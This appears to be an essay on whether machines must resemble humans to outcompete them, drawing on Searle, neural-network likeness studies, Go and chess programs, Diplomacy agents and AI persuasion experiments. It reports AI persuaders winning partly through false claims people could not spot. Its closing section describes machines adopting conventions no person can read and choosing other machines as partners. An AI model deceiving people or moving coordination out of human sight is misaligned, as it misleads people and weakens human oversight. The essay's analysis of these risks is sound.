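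Searle later used a similar argument against the idea that machines might destroy us. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Computers manipulate symbols without being conscious of anything.
2. Without consciousness, a machine can't have real motives.
3. A superintelligence would deliberately destroy us only if it had a real motive to do so.
4. So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us are not a real danger.

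Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes Searle's verdict that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) finds Searle's review persuasive and highlights his distinction between things that exist whatever we think, such as mountains, and things that exist only relative to an observer. Searle put a computer's intelligence in the second group.

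The philosopher David Chalmers had already given what is probably the best reply, which a commenter quotes in answer to Forumite (2022), *Searle vs Bostrom*. Chalmers proposed measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does, and argued that if machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. Searle partly agreed. The same commenter quotes him asking who would care that a computer is unconscious if it can fly aeroplanes and win at chess. He insisted only that malice has to be real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

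But harm doesn't require malice. The introduced plants that crowd out native ones have no motives. A chess program may not want anything, but it can still take your queen. If a machine reliably acts in ways that gain it customers, electricity or land, its rivals will have less of them, whatever is going on inside it. Searle may be right that its "goals" exist only in an observer's interpretation, but the same could be said of a missile's "target", which the missile can still destroy.

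Anyone who thinks that understanding or consciousness would protect us therefore has to say what a machine without it would do differently. In Searle's room, the answer is nothing, because he stipulates that the replies are as good as a native speaker's. A translator competing with the room for customers would gain nothing from its lack of understanding. (She would probably win on speed, since a man with a rulebook might take years over each sentence, but a computer wouldn't.)

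Alternatively, the missing property might affect performance. Deutsch said in 2022 that an AI couldn't recognise a new disease and explain how it develops, as a human doctor could. If this task requires understanding, a machine without it will keep failing, and doctors will keep an advantage. Hospitals can test this prediction without settling what understanding is. If a machine starts to succeed, doctors lose that advantage, even if philosophers agree that the machine still understands nothing.

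In his keynote address *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is about as relevant as "whether Submarines Can Swim", as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Dijkstra on thinking machines* (2005). English speakers don't say that submarines swim, but this has no bearing on how fast or how far submarines travel. The comparison works well for contests but less well for consciousness, because whether a machine can suffer is more than a question about words and would matter morally.

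Deutsch and Pinker disagree about whether an AGI would be conscious. Deutsch thinks it inevitably would be, because brains contain nothing but computation. Pinker thinks a machine could be just as capable of solving problems in general with "no one home". Neither view implies that humans would be safe from being outcompeted.

### What any capable mind may need

These arguments suggest some features that any broadly capable mind may share, but they don't show that a superior mind must be human-like. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun, who wants systems that learn world models from their senses, have a consistent memory, plan their actions to meet an objective, and reason. Dreyfus's horse race example adds to this list the ability to notice what is relevant, and Deutsch's account of guessing and criticism the ability to find and correct one's own mistakes.

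Deutsch also argues that a creative mind must be free to consider any idea. Someone in 1900 who wanted to produce plenty of electricity could not have known that the properties of the uranium atom would help. A machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch says a creative mind must also be able to change its goals, since it has to choose between steam, solar power and other approaches. Pinker accepts that such a machine might need unlimited knowledge but asks why its goals would have to be unlimited as well. His doubt seems justified, because an engineer can give up on steam, try uranium and still want electricity.

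Each item on the list describes a job that some part of the mind has to do, but not how it does it. A memory could consist of connections between neurons, a network's weights or a file of notes. Two minds could therefore share every item and still differ greatly in their detailed structure. How closely real networks resemble brains is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by measuring both.

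The list itself is uncertain. Deutsch notes that thinking, in his sense, is only known to have begun once, in our ancestors. With one case, it is hard to tell which of our traits all thinkers need and which we just happen to have. Narrow contests require even less, since a chess program can beat everyone alive without remembering its previous game.

Nothing on the list requires hunger, hands, a childhood or a fear of death. A machine could have all the listed features and still be less like us than a cat, which has at least some of them and is also a warm-blooded animal that eats, sleeps and feels pain.

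## Whether machines grew more human-like as they improved

Artificial neural networks range from hopeless to superhuman at the same task. By comparing many of them with living brains, researchers can measure whether networks have become more like us as they improved. If there is only one good way to recognise a dog or read a sentence, the best networks should also be the most human-like, but if there are several, a network could overtake us while becoming less like us.

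For some years, better neural networks were also more brain-like. From 2013, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that networks built to recognise objects responded to pictures in much the same way as neurons in monkeys' brains, and that more accurate networks matched the neurons more closely. This raised hopes that engineers would explain vision as a by-product of building better software.

### How researchers measure likeness

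A network's units and a brain's neurons don't pair up one to one. Researchers instead test whether the units together carry the information that a neuron responds to. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record a neuron's responses while a monkey looks at a set of images.
2. Run the same images through the network and note how active each unit in one layer is.
3. Using some of the images, find the weighted sum of the units that best matches the neuron.
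4. Use that sum to predict the neuron's responses to the other images.
5. Repeat this for every layer and keep the best result.

A neuron doesn't respond identically to the same image every time, so no prediction can be perfect. If the highest achievable correlation for a neuron is 0.8 and the network's predictions reach 0.4, the network scores 0.5. A high score shows that the network and the brain pick out similar things in the images, though they may use different calculations.

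Another method compares the parts of an image that matter to people with those that matter to a network. In a game called ClickMe, people highlight the parts of a picture that they think identify the object. Researchers calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's decision, then check how well the resulting map agrees with what people highlighted.

For language, researchers use *surprisal*, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability:

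surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has ten. People spend longer reading words they don't expect. Researchers first predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, then add a model's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves.

Predicting how neurons respond tests similarity of structure. Surprisal compares a model's output with how people read, so it is closer to a test of similar behaviour. The maps fall in between, since they show what a decision depends on but not how the network or the person reaches it.

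### Vision

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the early trend has since reversed. In each of their three comparisons between networks and primates, likeness rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell.

The first comparison used Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of biological vision. It covers neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps primates recognise objects. Networks' predictions of these neurons' responses improved until the networks could correctly label about 70% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the responses. Among the leading networks above 70%, the more accurate ones predicted the responses less well.

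For the second comparison, Linsley and colleagues took hundreds of networks from a library that covers a decade of designs. They could also compare these networks with people, because an earlier team had measured how accurately five people labelled most of the ImageNet test pictures. Of the networks, 111 reached human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02, from 2023, predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed for phones.

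The third comparison measured how closely networks' maps matched the human ClickMe maps. The closest match came from a network that engineers had trained to resist deceptively altered images. Its maps accounted for about half of the variation in the human ones. The match fell steeply among more accurate networks, which relied more on things that people ignore, such as background textures and watermarks.

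Linsley and colleagues also looked for features that made a network brain-like. Among the less accurate networks, similarity to the brain increased with accuracy and the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, size, number of layers, variety of training data and type of design made no detectable difference.

The reversal may be partly an artifact of ImageNet, because a network can raise its score by learning which backgrounds tend to go with which labels in internet photographs, without getting any better at seeing. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Linsley and colleagues found similar reversals on harder versions of the test. A more serious limitation is that their trend lines follow the most brain-like networks at each level of accuracy, while individual networks vary a great deal. Even the best match left half of the neurons' variation unexplained, so no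 network was very close to a primate.

An earlier study suggests that the cause is how engineers train networks. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks with recordings of neurons in two monkeys. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' activity as well as one with 84.9%. The trade-off between accuracy and likeness affected every type of network, including those that learned without labels. The recordings covered only 95 neurons and 14 images per monkey, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

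The researchers then kept standard network designs and changed the training. Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong labels. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for looking at the wrong parts of the picture:

penalty = labelling error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

The number λ sets how much weight the human maps get in training. The researchers trained six networks this way, using maps for about 200,000 images. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, without losing accuracy.

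This result suggests that networks could see well whether or not they stayed like primates. Harmonised networks can be accurate too, but nothing in ordinary training favours the human way of looking, and an engineer who wants only the right label has no reason to collect 200,000 human maps.

Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that unfamiliar strategies may be highly valuable for analysing medical images, where a network might use a sign of disease that doctors have never noticed. It might also use the hospital name printed in the corner, which would fail on scans from elsewhere.

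### Reading

Language models show a similar rise and fall. Studies of small models had found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal (how improbable it rated each word) predicted how long people spent on that word. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite among larger models. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion weights. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and another from the eye movements of ten people who read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, the smallest model fit the reading times best, and the fit worsened with each larger model.

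The main reason seems to be that large models learn more facts from their training text than a human reader knows. Suppose an article gives a little-known politician's full name. After seeing his first name, a reader who has never heard of him might give his surname a chance of one in 1,000, a surprisal of about ten bits. A model trained on hundreds of articles about him might give it one in four, or two bits. The reader slows down at the surname, but the model's surprisal wrongly predicts that she won't. Oh and Schuler found that large models made this error most with names and other nouns and adjectives.

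Brain scans gave a similar result. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) used models from the same three families to predict activity in the brain's language areas. One set of scans came from 78 people listening to stories, and the other from a much smaller group reading short passages. Larger models did worse on both, although the trend in the smaller group was no longer statistically significant when Lin and Schuler averaged the scans across people. They expect newer and larger models to fit even worse, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest model they tested dates from 2022.

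Lin and Schuler also cite studies that found the opposite, with larger models predicting brain activity better. Those studies used the models' internal activity instead of their surprisal. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally computes probabilities for the next word only from the last one. Researchers can compute them from an earlier layer instead to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

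Kuribayashi and colleagues did this with 21 models and 15 sets of human data. Surprisal from the inner layers of large models fitted the human data at least as well as surprisal from small models. Early layers tended to match quick responses, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, while later layers tended to match slower ones, such as how long people take to choose between two possible next words. On one set of stories, the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of reading speed more than twice as much as the last fifth did. For the time taken to choose between two words, the last fifth improved predictions at least four times as much as the first.

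The largest models in this study had 64 layers and the smallest had six, so a large model had more chances to match the human data by luck. But luck wouldn't easily explain why early and late layers match different kinds of human response, though this pattern has exceptions. If Kuribayashi and colleagues are right, a large model computes something like a human reader's guess before producing a better final guess, which is the only one that counts in a contest to predict text.

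The decline with size may also depend on what people are reading. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text and compared them with three sets of eye movements. The figures show how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time:

| Text | 14 million weights | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
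|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The rows contain different amounts of data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Larger models did better on the novel, but on the news reports and encyclopedia passages the largest model did worse than the middle-sized one. One possible explanation is that reading times depend mainly on which words often occur together, while large models learn subtler patterns. That would fit the results for the news reports and encyclopedia passages, but not for the novel. Even the largest of these models is small, though, so predictions for the novel might also get worse at sizes that Zhu and colleagues didn't test.

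The evidence for a reversal is therefore weaker for language than for vision, and it depends on the text and the layer researchers examine. None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026, whose developers mostly don't let outsiders examine their models' inner layers.

### Go and chess

Board games offer a simpler comparison, because researchers can count how often a program picks the move a person would. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design to imitate moves from human games. They then tested how often each network's first choice matched the move that a professional had played:

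| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 51.3% |

AlphaGo Zero was worse than a program trained on human games at predicting professionals' moves, but it played Go much better and beat that program within its first day of training. After three days it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same method but also learned from human games. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a different kind of strategy from that of human players.

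The difference between AlphaGo Zero's play and human play is easy to exaggerate. A Go position often allows more than 200 moves, so a program that chose at random would match a professional's move less than 1% of the time. AlphaGo Zero matched about half of professionals' moves without having seen a human game. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, though it later preferred previously unknown variations. The larger version was stronger than the smaller one and matched professionals slightly more often, so greater strength did not always mean less resemblance. A Go program only has to win, so it loses nothing by playing moves that people wouldn't expect, unlike an agent that has to cooperate with them.

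DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its internal activity, although nothing in its training rewarded it for having them. To win at chess, humans and machines have to keep track of some of the same things, such as whether the king is safe.

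AlphaZero also seems to have ideas that people don't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal space. Where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, they looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

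v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's activity during the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity during the rejected one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one that used the fewest network units.

This produced far too many candidate concepts. The researchers first kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The earlier version had to disagree with the finished program about the best move in at least four fifths of the test positions, then improve after studying examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded any concept that patterns from human games could describe as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

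In one position, a grandmaster chose a natural move that put his bishop on a good square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked an enemy pawn into advancing, and only then brought it back to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

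Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The study had four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They note that studying AlphaZero's answers may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though players at this level do that anyway.

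*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, described the new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is too general, because the researchers had discarded every concept they couldn't teach to another program. The experiment does suggest that people can learn some ideas that no human game contains, as Deutsch would expect. But the grandmasters learned them from a program that already had them, and afterwards they still missed more than half of its moves.

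### Shared world or shared design

Networks might come to resemble one another, or us, simply because they learn about the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT named this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are like two shadows of one animal. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text should represent the world more and more similarly as they improve.

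To test this, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. They checked which pictures a vision network represented as most similar, then whether a language model represented the captions of those pictures as similar too. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely. However, the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

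Huh and colleagues' hypothesis can also be true if networks are converging on a way of seeing that isn't ours. Their study mostly compared networks with each other, while Linsley and colleagues compared networks with primates.

Even when networks agree, the reason may be that they were built or trained alike, rather than that they learned about the same world. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell translated between the internal codes of different text networks without any matched examples to learn from. This would hardly be possible if the networks organised meanings in unrelated ways. But most of these networks had similar designs and had learned from similar text, and either fact could explain the result.

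To separate these explanations, researchers can keep one the same and change the other:

| Experiment | If shared data produces the likeness | If shared design produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs, same data | Networks end up alike | Networks end up different |
| Same design, different data | Networks end up different | Networks end up alike |

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, came close to the second experiment. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 are language models with the same design and size, but LLaMA-2 learned mostly from English and Baichuan2 mostly from Chinese. For comparison, Guo and colleagues included XLM-R, which learned from many languages. A score of 1 is the best that the noise in the scans allows:

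| Model | English speakers | Chinese speakers | French speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 each matched speakers of its main language best, so training text made a large difference even between models of the same design. The study covers only three languages, and a different laboratory scanned each group of speakers. The two models' training texts may also have differed in quality. Still, the result fits the vision studies, where networks of very different designs became less like primates in much the same way and a change in training reversed this.

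This evidence doesn't show that the world itself makes minds alike, because people selected the data. They took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and wrote the text. A network trained on this material learns about the world as people have recorded it, so some likeness to us would be unsurprising even if the world could be represented equally well in many other ways.

Birds avoid this problem because they weren't trained on human photographs. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and their brains lack the six-layered cortex that mammals use for much of their thinking. Yet New Caledonian crows make tools, and crows do about as well as apes on some tests of reasoning. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how the circuits that process sights and sounds develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar jobs and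 have broadly similar connections, but their neurons form in different parts of the brain and at different times. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals had probably evolved this kind of processing separately.

Bird and mammal brains are therefore alike at some levels of detail but not others. They can do similar things, and their circuits connect in partly similar ways, but those circuits develop differently. Even this case doesn't fully separate the effects of the world from the effects of design, because birds and mammals both have neurons and inherited some types of brain cell from their common ancestor.

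Engineers could run a cleaner test by training networks of very different designs on recordings that nobody had selected, such as years of video and sound from a drifting buoy. If the networks still divided the world into the same objects and events, the best explanation would be the world they shared. If their representations also matched those in the brains of gulls that live over the same water, that would be evidence that the world favours one way of representing it.

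## Contests that depend on human conventions

A Go program can win with moves its opponent doesn't understand, but a self-driving car that confuses other drivers may cause a crash. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-way stop, where a car has to follow human drivers' customs even if it has worked out a different solution. Contests like this are the best evidence that a machine may have to resemble us in some way to beat us.

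A *convention* is a way of acting that is useful because enough others do the same, such as driving on the left in Britain. Someone who drives on the right there gains nothing from being an excellent driver.

### Why self-play works against one opponent

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without seeing a human game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* why self-play works for games like Go but can fail for others. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that in a balanced game of this kind, each player has a strategy that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time.

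A program that plays against itself has an opponent that keeps learning to exploit its mistakes, so it has to correct them. With a suitable algorithm and enough computing, it approaches the strategy that doesn't lose on average. It needs no human data because the strategy is safe against everyone. (Real programs stop short of this ideal, which is how KataGo could have a blind spot.)

This guarantee doesn't hold when success requires cooperation. Suppose two programs learn to drive by practising only with each other. They might settle on the left or the right, and either choice would give them a perfect safety record. Nothing in their practice could reveal which side people use in France, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about language. Two programs that had to invent their own language would almost certainly not invent English.

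### When a better convention loses

Suppose that people meet in random pairs, and each person uses either an old convention or a new one. If both use the old convention, each earns 1. If both use the new one, each earns 3. If they use different conventions, neither earns anything. When a share p of the population uses the new convention, the average earnings per meeting are

- old convention: 1 × (1 − p)
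- new convention: 3 × p

The new convention pays more when 3p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than a quarter.

| Share using the new convention | Old convention earns | New convention earns |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A lone newcomer earns nothing, even though everyone would be three times as well off if they all switched. Improving the new convention lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If matching on it earned 99 instead of 3, one person in a hundred would still have to use it before others would gain by switching.

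### Diplomacy without human data

Researchers at Meta (then Facebook) ran into this problem with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Everyone writes down their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone can do so without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

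In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA scored 78% after an adjustment for luck, and it won all 13 of its games as Austria. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but could still be beaten, and a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.

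The team then trained a version for seven players and tested it against three programs that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates human moves, and SearchBot also looks one turn ahead. HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. In each test, one program played against six copies of another. If all seven players were equally good, each would score about 14.3%.

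| Other program | DORA alone among six copies of it | It alone among six copies of DORA |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| A second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

DORA scored more than an equal share only against DipNet, the weakest of the three. A lone SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were simply the worse player. Whichever program was alone usually did badly. Bakhtin and colleagues think DORA learned a style of play that works well among players who share it but is very different from the human one.

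The second DORA, in the last row of the table, had the same design, training method and aim as the first, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Surprisingly, neither could work with a group of copies of the other. Similar structure therefore doesn't guarantee shared conventions, even between machines.

### A penalty for straying from human play

The team's next agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make. Jacob and colleagues had introduced the method, in which each player tries to maximise

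u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

- π is the player's policy, which gives the probability of each possible action.
- u(π) is the reward the player can expect from that policy, given what the others do.
- τ is the *anchor policy*, a prediction of what a person would do, learned by imitating human games.
- KL(π‖τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from τ. For each action, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under τ, then average these using the probabilities in π.
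- λ sets how much the distance from human play matters.

For example, suppose people attack 90% of the time in some position and retreat 10%. An agent that always attacks has a divergence of about 0.1, and one that always retreats has a divergence of about 2.3. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, always retreating is preferable only if it raises the expected reward by at least 0.22. If λ is 0.0001, a gain of 0.00022 is enough.

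To predict the game, Diplodocus treated every player as drawn from a mixture of types, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. So it expected others to play much as people do, and played almost purely to score best among such players.

Pure imitation would have been simpler, but it produces weak players. Jacob and colleagues note that a chess program trained to imitate people rated 1900 to 1999 plays below their level in all but the fastest games. It has learned which moves those players make but doesn't plan ahead as they do.

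In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a machine but not which. Each agent played 50 games:

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

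"High" and "Low" refer to the values of λ used in training. BRBot trained to do as well as possible against imitations of human players. The regular players were the 39 people and four agents that played at least five games, and the ranking also adjusts for the strength of their opponents.

The standard error on each Diplodocus score was four percentage points, and the best regular human player averaged 25%, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Its lead over DORA is more convincing, because DORA had similar training apart from the penalty and scored only about half as high. Starting from human data without keeping the penalty also failed to match Diplodocus. In a separate test among mostly human-like programs, an agent that began with human games and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions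 of Diplodocus.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". In one game it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, apparently because it did not account for people wanting revenge. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

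### Adding language

Cicero, another Diplomacy agent that Meta introduced in 2022, could also negotiate in English. In an online league it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Some reports concluded that it had mastered negotiation.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The most helpful kind of message gained a copy an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which could easily have been chance, while starting as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. They then ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players, although people could reliably tell it was the machine and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than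 they were.

Cicero won without passing for human. It had the conventions it needed, since it had learned from human games and wrote in English, but it relied mainly on strategy. These games don't show whether good conversation would have been enough without good strategy.

More recent language models can play Diplomacy without special training, because they have already learned English, and a good deal about how people bargain, from human writing. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had a range of models play as France against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 was among the best, and it stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew, although relations usually get worse as that happens. This may have hurt its results. Without messages, o3 beat another strong model, Kimi-K2, by a clear margin, but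 with messages the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends.

No people took part in these games, so the results can't show how well the models coordinate with humans. Duffy and colleagues also cite earlier work by Akata and colleagues, who found that language models did well in games that reward self-interest but struggled with coordination, although better prompts helped. Newer models have since surpassed all the models tested in these studies.

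### Predicting people without being like them

These experiments support the conclusion that a mind must anticipate and match human behaviour to beat us in this game, but needn't think as we do. DORA failed among human-like players because it couldn't anticipate or match what they did. Diplodocus could, and that was enough for it to succeed. On each turn it considered up to 30 likely actions for each player and calculated a set of strategies that fitted together, which is far more arithmetic than anyone could do in the five minutes allowed.

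Diplodocus didn't have to share people's values. Every other player wanted to win, and it was trying to stop them. Similarly, a con artist has to speak his victim's language, dress appropriately and know what she will believe, but he doesn't want what she wants.

Following a convention requires some similarity of behaviour, but only where other people have to match what you do. A visitor to Britain has to drive on the left but can choose her own route. One expert thought Diplodocus-Low sometimes made moves that were stronger than a person's and that nobody would expect from one.

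The best way to make some predictions about people may be to work like them inside. But Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the inner layers of a large language model can match human reading behaviour even when its final output doesn't. A machine could likewise contain a good model of people and use it for its own purposes, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

Fitting in may not be enough if people refuse to deal with machines. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the players in their tournament anonymous partly because people might have joined forces against a known machine. If customers or voters did the same, a machine could follow every convention and still lose. Cicero's victories suggest that a recognised machine can sometimes still win, at least in a board game.

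### Persuading people

Persuasion is a useful test because people decide who wins. An argument that is brilliant by some alien standard still fails if nobody finds it convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader across four experiments and almost 19,000 conversations.

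In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The figures show how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved it:

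| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages with more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

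The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, possibly because of its pace.

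The AI had to write in English and use reasons that British people find relevant, which it could do because it had learned from human text. Beyond that, it won by doing something no person can do. Some of the extra information was false. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had spent several years raising money for. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

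When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The experiments also tested only written conversations between strangers. A family doctor or an old friend may have the advantage of trust built over years, which hours of debate practice can't provide. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can win short written contests for human opinion, but much weaker evidence about elections or long business relationships.

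### When most participants are machines

Machines have so far had to fit in with people, but this may reverse if machines become the majority. In the example of the two conventions, the new one works better once more than a quarter of the population uses it, and people who keep the old one do worse with every machine that joins. The programs that learned from human games were in a similar position when each played alone among six DORAs, and none scored above 3.2%. A person who relied on the same conventions would probably have struggled too.

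Machines might need less than a quarter of the population, because they can choose to deal mostly with each other. If the members of a small group have a share r of their meetings with each other, they earn 3r from the new convention, while almost everyone else earns 1 from the old one. The group does better once r exceeds a third. For instance, the ordering software of a few warehouses and delivery firms could adopt a format that no person can read, even if the rest of the economy never used it.

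A machine could also use both conventions, one with people and the other with machines. It would earn 1 from each meeting with a person and 3 from each meeting with another machine. People would still earn 1 per meeting, so they would lose nothing as long as the machines kept meeting them, but a machine that could choose its partners would choose other machines.

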